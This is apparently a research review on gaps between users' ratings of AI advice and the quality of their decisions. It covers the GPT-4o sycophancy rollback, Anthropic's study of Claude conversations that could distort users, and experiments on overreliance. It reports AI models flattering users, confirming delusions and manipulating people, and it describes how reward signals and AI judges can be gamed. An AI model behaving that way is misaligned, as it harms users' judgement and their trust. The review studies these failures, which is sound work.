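| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers rated the two versions almost equally at first, although one led to much worse decisions. A company that asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better version. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on expert raters, because Liang and colleagues varied only the timing of the ratings during training and then measured real people's decisions.

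The method needs no real customers during training, because a language model can simulate the outcome. Even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, the assistant can't improve its rating by raising false hopes, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the assistant wrote. The method should work best where outcomes are quick and clear, such as whether a television turns out to have 8K resolution. The results of advice about a marriage or a career would be much harder to simulate, because they may take years to appear and people may disagree about whether they were good.

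## Thumbs-up data from ChatGPT and Claude

Liang and colleagues trained their shopping assistants with a simulated customer, but companies can also collect ratings from real users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI added such ratings to the training of a ChatGPT model, then withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic. A later study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, found that users gave higher approval than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions.

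### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

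*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second account, from 2 May, explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

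An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, even though the scores on each signal are the same.

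OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account gives the weights or describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it is unclear how much. The first account describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of training, so April's change may have been how directly OpenAI used them.

### Why the tests did not stop the launch

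Before launching the update, OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, which compares two versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use each one. These users seemed to like the update.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them whether or not its advice has improved. Good ratings therefore could not rule out sycophancy. None of the other tests required for a launch measured it, although staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users rather than harm to ordinary users who want support for a rash decision.

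Some expert testers who tried the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It launched the model because users who had tried it responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The testers may deserve less credit than they get in hindsight, because OpenAI does not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If testers have doubts about most updates, a vague sense that something is off would be a poor reason to cancel a launch. A specific test for sycophancy would have been more useful.

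User feedback may also have helped to expose the problem. OpenAI lists it among the signals it monitored over the weekend before withdrawing the update, but doesn't specify whether this meant ratings or written complaints. Unlike a thumbs-down, a written complaint can explain what is wrong with an answer.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users raised serious concerns in about 9.5% of them, such as that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts. Other users valued the support, and some compared it to established principles of psychotherapy. Some people lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work rested on flattery, though they may well have approved of the same answers before then.

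OpenAI promised several changes after the withdrawal:

- It would test for sycophancy before releasing a model.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if A/B tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight, and some updates would first go to volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.
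- Users would be able to choose between several default personalities.

The first two changes most directly address what went wrong, because they no longer base the decision on users' approval alone. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide than an immediate rating, but only if people eventually find out that the advice was bad. A choice of personalities could even let people who enjoy flattery ask for more of it, though OpenAI plans to offer this control only where it is safe.

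OpenAI did not report whether people made worse decisions with the update, so the case is weaker evidence for a performance–preference dissociation than an experiment that measures both. But it shows that a company can release a model with good user ratings and decide within days that its answers are unacceptable.

### Looking for distortion in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one, from none to severe, for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

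A conversation could distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or invented facts. It could distort value judgements if the user relied on Claude to decide what was right or who was a good person. It could distort actions if the user handed over personal decisions, for example by having Claude write every message to a romantic interest and sending them unchanged. Help with code or other technical tasks did not count as distortion.

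The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what they do afterwards. They separately looked for signs that distortion had already occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

To study approval, they used a different set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-ups. The first two rows of the table come from the December sample and the last two from the rated conversations:

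| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that distortion had occurred | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Approval with moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Approval with signs that distortion had occurred | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

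Severe cases were rare, but at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases daily. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. In one group of conversations, it treated everyday events such as technical glitches as proof that the user was under surveillance. It made things up less often, so a company could reduce factual errors in general and still leave much of this problem unsolved.

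### Approval after something has gone wrong

People who regretted a message Claude had written could see that something had gone wrong, and some wrote that they "regretted it instantly" or that the message did not sound like them. People who had come to believe a conspiracy theory mostly kept believing it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Ratings given after a bad outcome may therefore reveal poor advice only if the person recognises the outcome as bad. A convinced conspiracy theorist asked for another rating a month later might give another thumbs-up.

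However, part of the difference comes from how the researchers detected distortion. For actions and value judgements, the signs often included regret, and someone who blames Claude for a bad decision is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who took Claude's advice and were happy with it would usually not be in this group. For beliefs, the signs included statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to go with approval.

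Anthropic overstates the finding in its summary when it reports that users tend to rate these conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on Claude's output. Approval stayed above average among users who had acted on false beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the low ratings came mainly from users who acted and then showed regret.

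The result for value judgements is the least certain because the researchers could not find a confirmed example of this kind of distortion to test their classifier on. For beliefs and actions, they had at least a handful. The classifier found no distorted value judgements in the December sample, though it must have flagged some of the rated conversations, since the researchers report their approval rate.

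The comparison is also between different conversations, not between one person's ratings before and after an outcome. Liang and colleagues collected both ratings from the same shoppers, so their experiment is better evidence that learning the outcome changes ratings. The Claude data add cases involving real personal problems and give reason to doubt that people will always learn the outcome.

### Why flagged conversations might get more thumbs-ups

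The above-average approval may be due to people liking to have their beliefs confirmed and their decisions made for them. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make this plausible, since their participants preferred advice that took their side. But the Claude study is observational, so it does not show how the same user would have rated a more balanced answer at the same point in the conversation.

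Conversation length might be the explanation. A moderate or severe rating often required a repeated pattern, and many of the flagged conversations had dozens of exchanges. People who dislike Claude's answers may leave before such a pattern can develop, so those who stay would be more satisfied than average. Topic probably isn't the explanation, because the researchers found consistent patterns across topics.

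Timing could also explain some of the difference. Approval of all rated conversations rose from 73–76% in the last three months of 2024 to 81–84% from May 2025 onwards. Flagged conversations also became more common over the year, especially after May, so a disproportionate share of them would come from months when approval was higher overall.

For a rough estimate of the effect of timing, suppose that flagged conversations were three times as common from May 2025 as before, and that users rated them exactly like other conversations from the same month. Their approval rate would be about 81.2%, or 1.4 points above the overall average, without any preference for distortion. Adjusting for month would be a simple way to check this, but the researchers describe no such adjustment. Timing can't explain the low approval among people who regretted their actions, because signs of such regret also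 became somewhat more common over the period.

The researchers also compared each topic's popularity in a month with how many of its conversations they had flagged. For mental health and psychology, the correlation was 0.92. This is weak evidence of a preference, because any two things that rise over the same 14 months will be correlated. The correlation for software development was −0.92, which probably doesn't mean that programmers avoid Claude when it becomes more likely to distort their beliefs.

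The people who rate conversations may also not be representative of all users. Feedback is voluntary, and Anthropic expects people to give it more often when an answer is especially good or bad. The approval rates therefore do not measure how the average user feels about these conversations.

The classifier adds further uncertainty. In a check on 50 conversations, its ratings exactly matched a human's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference can change whether a conversation is flagged, since only moderate and severe ratings counted. The initial filter also removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

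### A preference model gave little protection

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour answers that could distort a user's judgement. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers tested it on 360 invented conversations, chosen from 3,600 because they were especially likely to produce potentially distorting answers.

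For each conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 possible replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which ones supported distortion. The researchers then used the preference model to pick the best of N replies (best-of-N sampling). As N grew, the share of chosen replies that supported distortion did not change substantially, so the preference model neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged distortion.

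This is more reassuring than the thumbs data, which suggest that users might reward such answers. Training for honesty and harmlessness may have offset some of that preference, much as OpenAI's primary signal had limited sycophancy. But this preference model would do little to help a company stop its chatbot from giving these answers. A flat average could also hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others, as Shapira and colleagues found with sycophancy.

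The researchers published four examples in which the model preferred the answer they considered worse. The last column shows how often a person would choose the more directive answer if the scores follow the standard Bradley–Terry formula:

| What the user wanted to know | Score, more directive answer | Score, answer that left more to the user | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do first on an overwhelming day | 0.84 | −0.14 | 73% |
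| Whether to give a screaming toddler more television | 1.25 | 0.56 | 67% |
| How to respond to an upset daughter | 1.85 | 1.23 | 65% |
| Whether to send a message to a roommate | 1.03 | 0.63 | 60% |

These examples show that the researchers' idea of distortion was broad. In the first, the user hadn't eaten by 1pm, couldn't think straight and asked the AI to "just decide". In both answers, the AI recommended stopping work to eat. In the directive one, it then set out a 45-minute work session, while in the other it said the user knew their own situation better and asked which option sounded more doable. Many people would reasonably find the directive answer more helpful, and being told to eat lunch seems unlikely to harm them.

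The AI judge was also inconsistent. It sometimes classified replies differently when the researchers could see no relevant difference, and sometimes classified identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase such as "you know best". A chatbot trained to get favorable classifications from this judge might learn to add that phrase without changing its advice.

### When users want to hand over a decision

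Sharma and colleagues accept that high approval might reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI, as well as a short-term preference that people later regret. Users often asked Claude directly what to do or whether they were wrong, and seldom pushed back. Deferring can be sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. If someone willingly hands over a decision and is still happy with the result once they understand it, a thumbs-up may be an accurate rating.

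The researchers could not separate these users from those who would later regret the decision, because they analysed each conversation on its own and interviewed no one. They suggest interviews and studies that follow people across several conversations. Researchers could also run a randomised trial, giving some users a more directive version of Claude and others a version that helps them decide for themselves, then asking both groups weeks later what they did and whether they would make the same choice again. For false beliefs, they would also have to check the facts, since the users most affected might still be satisfied.

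## Where the gap appears, disappears and reverses

These are the main experiments that measured both decisions and ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Participant counts cover everyone in the experiment, including groups outside the comparison.

| Gap? | Task | Study | People | Better decisions | Better ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Judging the fat in a meal | Buçinca and colleagues, 2020 | 102 | Example plates, when the AI was wrong* | Ingredient lists* |
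| Yes | Swapping ingredients, people who enjoy thinking | Buçinca and colleagues, 2021 | 199, split at the median | Forcing steps, when the AI was wrong* | Simple explanations* |
| Yes | Sorting news, with the more accurate AI | Ma and colleagues | 140 | Devil's advocate, when the AI was wrong* | Analyser* |
| Yes | Admitting graduate students | *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* | 153 | Discussion with the AI* | Ordinary recommendation, for trust* |
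| Yes | Choosing a car | Spatharioti and colleagues | 90 | Search engine, on the last question* | Chatbot* |
| Yes | Answering medical questions | Kim and colleagues | 404 | First-person hedges* | No hedges* |
| Yes | Judging imagined quarrels | Cheng and colleagues | 1,605 | Critical advice* | Sycophantic advice* |
| Not shown | Swapping ingredients, everyone | Buçinca and colleagues, 2021 | 199 | Forcing steps, when the AI was wrong* | No significant difference in trust or preference |
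| Not shown | Reviewing AI-written plans | Ghosh and colleagues | 214 | Assumption questions rather than what-if questions* | No significant difference |
| Not shown | Estimating house prices | Le and colleagues | 302 | Evidence for all options rather than a prediction* | No significant difference |
| Not shown | Choosing a car with coloured answers | Spatharioti and colleagues | 120 | Colours* | No significant difference |
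| Not shown | Financial, moral and other tasks | Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | Ordinary chatbot rather than a more sycophantic one (significant in some analyses) | Ordinary chatbot* |
| Other direction | Trading chips | Zhu and colleagues | 243 | Delegate (uncertain) | Adviser* |
| Other direction | Diagnosing misleading cases, without AI | O'Sullivan and Schofield | 76 | No significant difference | Checklist, well received in interviews |

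The less popular design's effect on overall accuracy depended heavily on how often the AI was wrong. The design did not significantly raise overall accuracy in the two meal experiments and the news experiment, where the AI was right on 75–90% of cases. It significantly raised overall accuracy for the graduate applications and the medical questions, where the AI was right only about half the time.

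Whether a gap appears also depends on which ratings count as preference, since lower trust may only mean that people noticed the AI's mistakes. Without the trust ratings, the graduate applications would no longer show a gap. The other six gaps would remain, although the preference for ingredient lists was borderline.

People do not always rate a design lower when it takes more effort. In the two cases marked "other direction", they favoured something that took more effort. Players in the trading game preferred approving moves to having the delegate act for them, and doctors welcomed a checklist that had no measurable benefit. People in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues also rated the combined review questions more helpful than assumption questions alone, although they found the combined questions more demanding.

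### Explanations that are easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was usually right on 80% of the mazes. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

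A simple version of the researchers' cost-benefit account is that someone checks the AI's answer if

e × B > c,

where e is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the value of getting the right answer and c is the cost of checking. Suppose e is 20% and a right answer earns 50 cents. If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worth an average of 10 cents. Someone who feels that solving a large maze is worth 15 cents of effort will accept the AI's answer unchecked. If tracing a highlighted route costs only 4 cents of effort, the same person will check.

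The results mostly fit this account. Highlighting made no clear difference in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, but it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in 50-by-50 mazes. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than with highlighting, and about as much as with no explanation. Written directions contain the same information as highlighting, but following them square by square is nearly as much work as solving the maze.

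In another version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. This shows that people will reject advice when the error is obvious, but the design isn't practical, because a system that can detect that its route crosses a wall should find another route.

The fifth study measured preference by how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, worth at most 10 cents, and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to estimate this amount for each person. People gave up about 19 more credits for highlighting than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 more for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones. The published rule for adjusting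 the offers does not reliably find the point at which someone would switch, so these figures are better for ranking the explanations than for estimating how much pay people would give up for each.

People preferred highlighting to written directions, and highlighting also led to less overreliance in medium mazes. This is good evidence that decisions and preferences can improve together. The comparison between maze sizes is weaker evidence, because people valued highlighting more in medium mazes than in easy ones even though it had not clearly reduced overreliance in either. They may have been paying to save effort, whether or not highlighting helped them catch mistakes.

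That suggests why making advice easier to check might avoid a trade-off. A forcing step takes time on every case but prevents a mistake only on some of those where the AI is wrong. A clear explanation can save time on every case, so people have a reason to like it even if they never notice an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not analyse their trust ratings in the main text, so their studies provide evidence about what people would pay for an explanation but not about how much they trusted the AI.

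Outside maze tasks, an explanation often doesn't reveal the AI's error. Casolin and colleagues found that a photograph of a similar-looking bird can make a wrong identification more convincing. Such an explanation is easy to read, so designers may wrongly assume that it lets people check the answer.

### Ratings that favoured the better design

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen and colleagues found that the best design for answering law school admission questions also had the best ratings. They divided 80 people into four groups and gave each person ten questions, six of which the AI answered correctly. Everyone saw the AI's answer. One group also saw a language model's explanation, another saw a human expert's explanation, and a third saw the AI's probability for each option.

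| | Answer only | Model's explanation | Expert's explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Clarity, out of 5 | – | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.74 |
| Trust, out of 5 | – | 4.45 | 3.80 | 4.00 |

The model's explanations led to significantly better overall accuracy than any other design. Clarity ratings also differed significantly between the three groups that gave them, but trust ratings did not. The result for wrong advice is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistics for it as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying error.

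The same kind of explanation did poorly on visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing piece of a pattern. In a study of 100 people, those who saw a model's explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences between designs fell just short of statistical significance. People rated the probabilities as the clearest, so here too the design with the best ratings had the best results.

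Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the support to the task. That is plausible, since people can check a verbal argument against a written question more easily than against a pattern. But ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the law questions, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles, so better explanations for the law questions could account for some of the difference.

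In a smaller study of the same kind of puzzle, changes in confidence did not match changes in accuracy. The 27 participants answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further.

Designs that demand more thought can also do poorly on both performance and preference. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. Each person answered alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with one of six additions to it. One group had to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's. This did not significantly improve their accuracy, and they gave lower ratings for trust and usefulness than people who saw a written explanation.

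The paper reports a similar result for people who had to answer questions about the AI's advice, but some of their ratings and those of people who saw a chart of past performance are switched between the text and the table. The paper also contradicts itself about whether written or visual explanations improved accuracy. With 18 people in each group, even the clearer results are tentative. A demanding step could also have reduced overreliance without raising overall accuracy.

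A lighter intervention may work as well as a forcing step. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by praising an expensive hotel with poor reviews. People followed 72% of the manipulative suggestions without warnings, 54% when an animated dog warned them at the time, and 63% when they also had to write a reply to each warning. The 63% figure did not differ significantly from either of the others. The groups had 30 people each, so a written reply might help slightly, but these results don't support requiring one.

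### Clinicians and mental health emergencies

Most of the people in these experiments were not professionals making decisions in their own field. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023) described the effect of forcing steps on psychiatric decisions as unexplored. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) have since tested that effect in the experiment where three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence. *AI Watchdog*, which cites the study, does not mention any ratings, so it is unclear whether the researchers collected them. The result is evidence against relying on forcing steps, but it doesn't show whether people disliked them.

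Changing the wording of the advice may work better, and it adds no step to the decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam et al., 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided for each whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Clinicians and non-experts both over-relied on biased recommendations, but biased flags that described a risk without recommending an action did not sway either group.

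Professionals' trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the advice's accuracy. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted AI triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. Trust and reliance rose together, so attitude and behaviour did not conflict. But if the psychologist and the AI make the same mistake, both measures will look good even though the advice is wrong.

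O'Sullivan and Schofield came closer to testing how professionals respond to a forcing step. But they interviewed 20 doctors separately from the trial, so they could not check whether the people who liked the checklist most benefited least from it.

Time is likely to matter more in a clinic than in an online experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. *Who Does What?* (2026) warns that forcing steps can even make people more likely to accept automated advice in some settings, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Doctors who tolerate an extra question in an experiment may click through it when it appears fifty times a day.

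### Higher stakes and personal differences

People rely less on wrong advice when they have more to gain from being right. In their fourth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and overreliance was lower with the larger bonus. Shimabukuro (2026), in an AI-assisted commentary, describes a similar result from an experiment by Shaw and Nave. Incentives raised the rate at which people overrode wrong AI answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with incentives and feedback, people were 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

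Neither result shows whether people like demanding designs more when their mistakes have consequences for them. They might, since the extra work would have a clearer purpose. Researchers could test this by varying the bonus and the design in the same experiment and collecting ratings for each combination. Calling the task "high-stakes" would not be enough, because participants may still have nothing to lose. The meal decisions in *Engaging with AI* would matter a great deal to someone with diabetes, but the participants were answering questions about a scenario.

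Need for cognition may also matter, but the evidence is less consistent than summaries suggest. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) repeats the claim that people who score high on it benefit more from forcing steps. In the hardest mazes, however, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign that need for cognition changed how much explanations helped. They suggest these mazes were so difficult that even people who enjoy thinking accepted the AI's answer.

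### Comparing designs or rating only one

Le and colleagues suspected that their designs for estimating house prices received similar ratings because each person saw only one. People who have never used the alternative may not see a short wait or an extra question as a drawback, but those who use both designs will notice the difference, and may exaggerate it because the comparison is so obvious.

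Whether people saw one design or both can't explain the whole pattern. Each person used only one design in the experiments on news, graduate applications, cars, medical questions and imagined quarrels, and a gap appeared in all five. A gap also appeared when people judged the fat in meals, though they saw both kinds of explanation. Because the tasks and designs also varied, the table can't show how much the method of comparison matters. A direct test would keep the task and the AI the same and randomly assign people to rate either one design or both.

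If each person uses both designs, researchers can also check whether individuals prefer the one they do worse with, as some participants did in the 2023 think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues. Researchers can't see this mismatch in group averages.

### How large is the gap?

It is unclear whether anyone has combined experiments on AI advice into a single estimate of the gap. Hornbæk and Law's meta-analysis covered ordinary software, not AI aids.

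The experiments with a gap varied widely in how much lower people rated the design that led to better decisions. As a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings, the difference was:

- 6% for trust when people judged the fat in meals
- 9% for willingness to use a chatbot with first-person hedges
- 18% for trust when people discussed graduate applications with the AI
- 33% for search experience when people chose a car

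An average of these figures would mean little, because they cover different attitudes and designs with little in common. It would be more useful to estimate the gap separately for forcing steps, explanations and hedges, using the same rating questions each time.

Selective reporting could make the gap look more common than it is. If researchers compare two equally popular designs on five unrelated ratings, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In roughly half of those cases, the difference would favour the design that leads to worse decisions. Chen, Luo and Sra tested five ratings for each of six designs, so one or two of the 30 tests would probably be significant by chance. They marked seven as significant, which is too many to attribute to chance alone, but one or two of those could easily be false positives.

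Small experiments can also exaggerate the size of a gap. With 20 people in each group and ratings that have a standard deviation of one point, a difference must be at least 0.64 points to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3 points, every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true size. A review that included only significant results would repeat the exaggeration.

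Some studies collect ratings but do not report them, as Ghosh and colleagues did with answers about using review questions at work. Such missing results could as easily show a gap between ratings and decisions as agreement between them.

Later papers can add to the distortion by repeating the most striking version of a result. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) states that people in the 2021 ingredient experiment gave the lowest ratings to the most effective forcing steps, although the three steps did not differ significantly in effectiveness or ratings. A citation count would include many papers describing a trade-off, but several of them would be repeating the same result.

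## Why satisfaction ratings miss the errors that matter

Someone who accepts wrong advice and never finds out has no reason to give the system a lower rating. This is probably the main reason ratings may not reflect decision quality, but some evidence supports several others, and more than one can apply in the same experiment.

### People may never learn which answers were wrong

Buçinca and colleagues don't mention telling people in the fat experiment whether their own decisions were right, and the 2021 ingredient experiment didn't tell people either. Ghosh and colleagues moved people straight from commenting on each draft to the questionnaire. Ma and colleagues told people how accurate the AI was overall, but it is unclear whether they also revealed the right category for each news item.

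When people aren't told which answers were wrong, a design can lose points for helping them notice errors. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and people give 5 points to every answer that seems fine and 1 point to every answer they notice is wrong. With an easy design they notice a quarter of the errors, so the average rating is 5 − 4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 4.8. With a more demanding design they notice half, and the average is 4.6. If they learned about every error, both designs would score 4.2.

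Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how feedback affects both ratings and reliance. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In one experiment, 123 people learned the right answer after each conversation. In another, 128 people did not. Everyone then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7:

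| | Right on all four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow its advice in real life, with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Would follow its advice in real life, no feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| How often it was wrong, with feedback | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong, no feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, people were not significantly less willing to follow a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row than one that had always been right. They did rate the unreliable chatbot as wrong more often, but they could not tell a chatbot that was always wrong from one that was wrong half the time.

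The researchers then randomly assigned 420 other students to get feedback or not. Students who got feedback rated the accurate adviser as more likeable and more reliable than the inaccurate one, but neither rating differed significantly between the two advisers when students got no feedback.

Ratings were sometimes the better guide, however. In the first experiment, people who had learned four times that the chatbot was wrong rated its reliability only 2.5, yet 61% of them ended up agreeing with it on the fifth question, which they had been unsure about. So a low rating doesn't guarantee that people will ignore bad advice.

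This is good evidence that people need feedback to rate an adviser accurately. It is weaker evidence about forcing steps or explanations, because the researchers varied the quality of the advice rather than the way people had to engage with it. They also instructed the chatbot to argue for wrong answers, and people may notice ordinary mistakes more or less easily than these deliberate ones.

### Most of the help is good

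Even with feedback, a design that helps people catch more errors may make little difference to any one person. In the ingredient experiment, forcing steps raised the average number of correct answers on the three questions with wrong advice by about 0.6. Someone who waited 30 seconds for the advice on each of the 12 scored questions would have waited six minutes for that improvement.

Participants would also have lost most of that gain by rejecting good advice, so a rating that perfectly reflected overall accuracy would have been almost the same for both kinds of design. This makes the small differences in trust and preference less puzzling. The ratings miss something important only if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, as it might when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug.

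In the fat experiment, example plates prevented an average of only 0.45 mistakes per person when the AI was wrong. Many people would have seen no benefit, even if someone had marked their answers.

### People notice speed and fluency at once

People notice straight away that an answer is quick or easy to read. In the car experiment, people were much more satisfied with the faster chatbot, although most of its users chose the wrong car on the last question.

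Jones and colleagues also compared conversations with the AI to one-line hints that gave only its answer. On the last question, the AI always argued against an answer that people had got right with an average confidence of 95%. After a conversation, 42% of people switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after a hint. Yet people rated the conversational AI as more likeable and more persuasive than the hints, even though they thought it more likely to have made mistakes.

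Liking the conversations was reasonable, given how they affected the earlier questions. These are the shares of people without feedback who initially disagreed with the AI and then adopted its answer:

| | Conversation | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 81% | 25% |
| The AI was wrong | 48% | 32% |

A feature can help people overall and still make the AI's errors more convincing. Compared with hints, conversations improved performance by 56 percentage points when the AI was right and reduced it by 16 when the AI was wrong. On these figures, people would do better with hints only if the AI were wrong in more than about 78% of disagreements.

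People also feel effort immediately, but it explains only some of the low ratings. In the news experiment by Ma and colleagues, people found the devil's advocate more mentally demanding than the analyser when the AI was more accurate. The researchers report no such difference with the less accurate AI, although the groups were small and a difference could have gone undetected. People were still reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate with the less accurate AI. In the experiment on diabetic meals, Chen and colleagues found that trust fell slightly, but satisfaction did not, when people had to estimate both their own confidence and the AI's. If people had mainly resented the extra work, satisfaction should have fallen too.

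### Trust questions partly measure reliance

Some trust questions measure, more or less directly, whether people would follow the AI. Jones and colleagues measured reliability by asking how likely people would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation. If a design makes people more careful about following an AI that is often wrong, this score should fall. A researcher who treats the lower score as a drawback is misreading the design's intended effect.

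Trust scores can also include things that have little to do with trust. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues averaged people's ratings of eight statements. One was about whether they felt safe relying on the aid to get the answers right, while others were about whether it worked quickly, whether it was predictable and whether they liked using it. A slower aid could therefore get a lower trust score even if people thought its advice was just as good.

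In the ingredient experiment, people who reported more trust accepted more of the AI's wrong choices, which gives some support for an overlap between trust and reliance. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant link between trust and accepting the AI's right choices, which is odd if trust is simply a willingness to follow advice. One possible reason is that people often agree with right advice because they found the answer themselves. Agreement with wrong advice is more likely to come from following the AI.

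Trust scores can also be too high. If an AI is right 75% of the time, a person who believes it is right 95% of the time trusts it too much. Asking people how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong would be more informative than asking whether they trust it, because researchers can compare the answer with the true number.

### People misjudge how well they did

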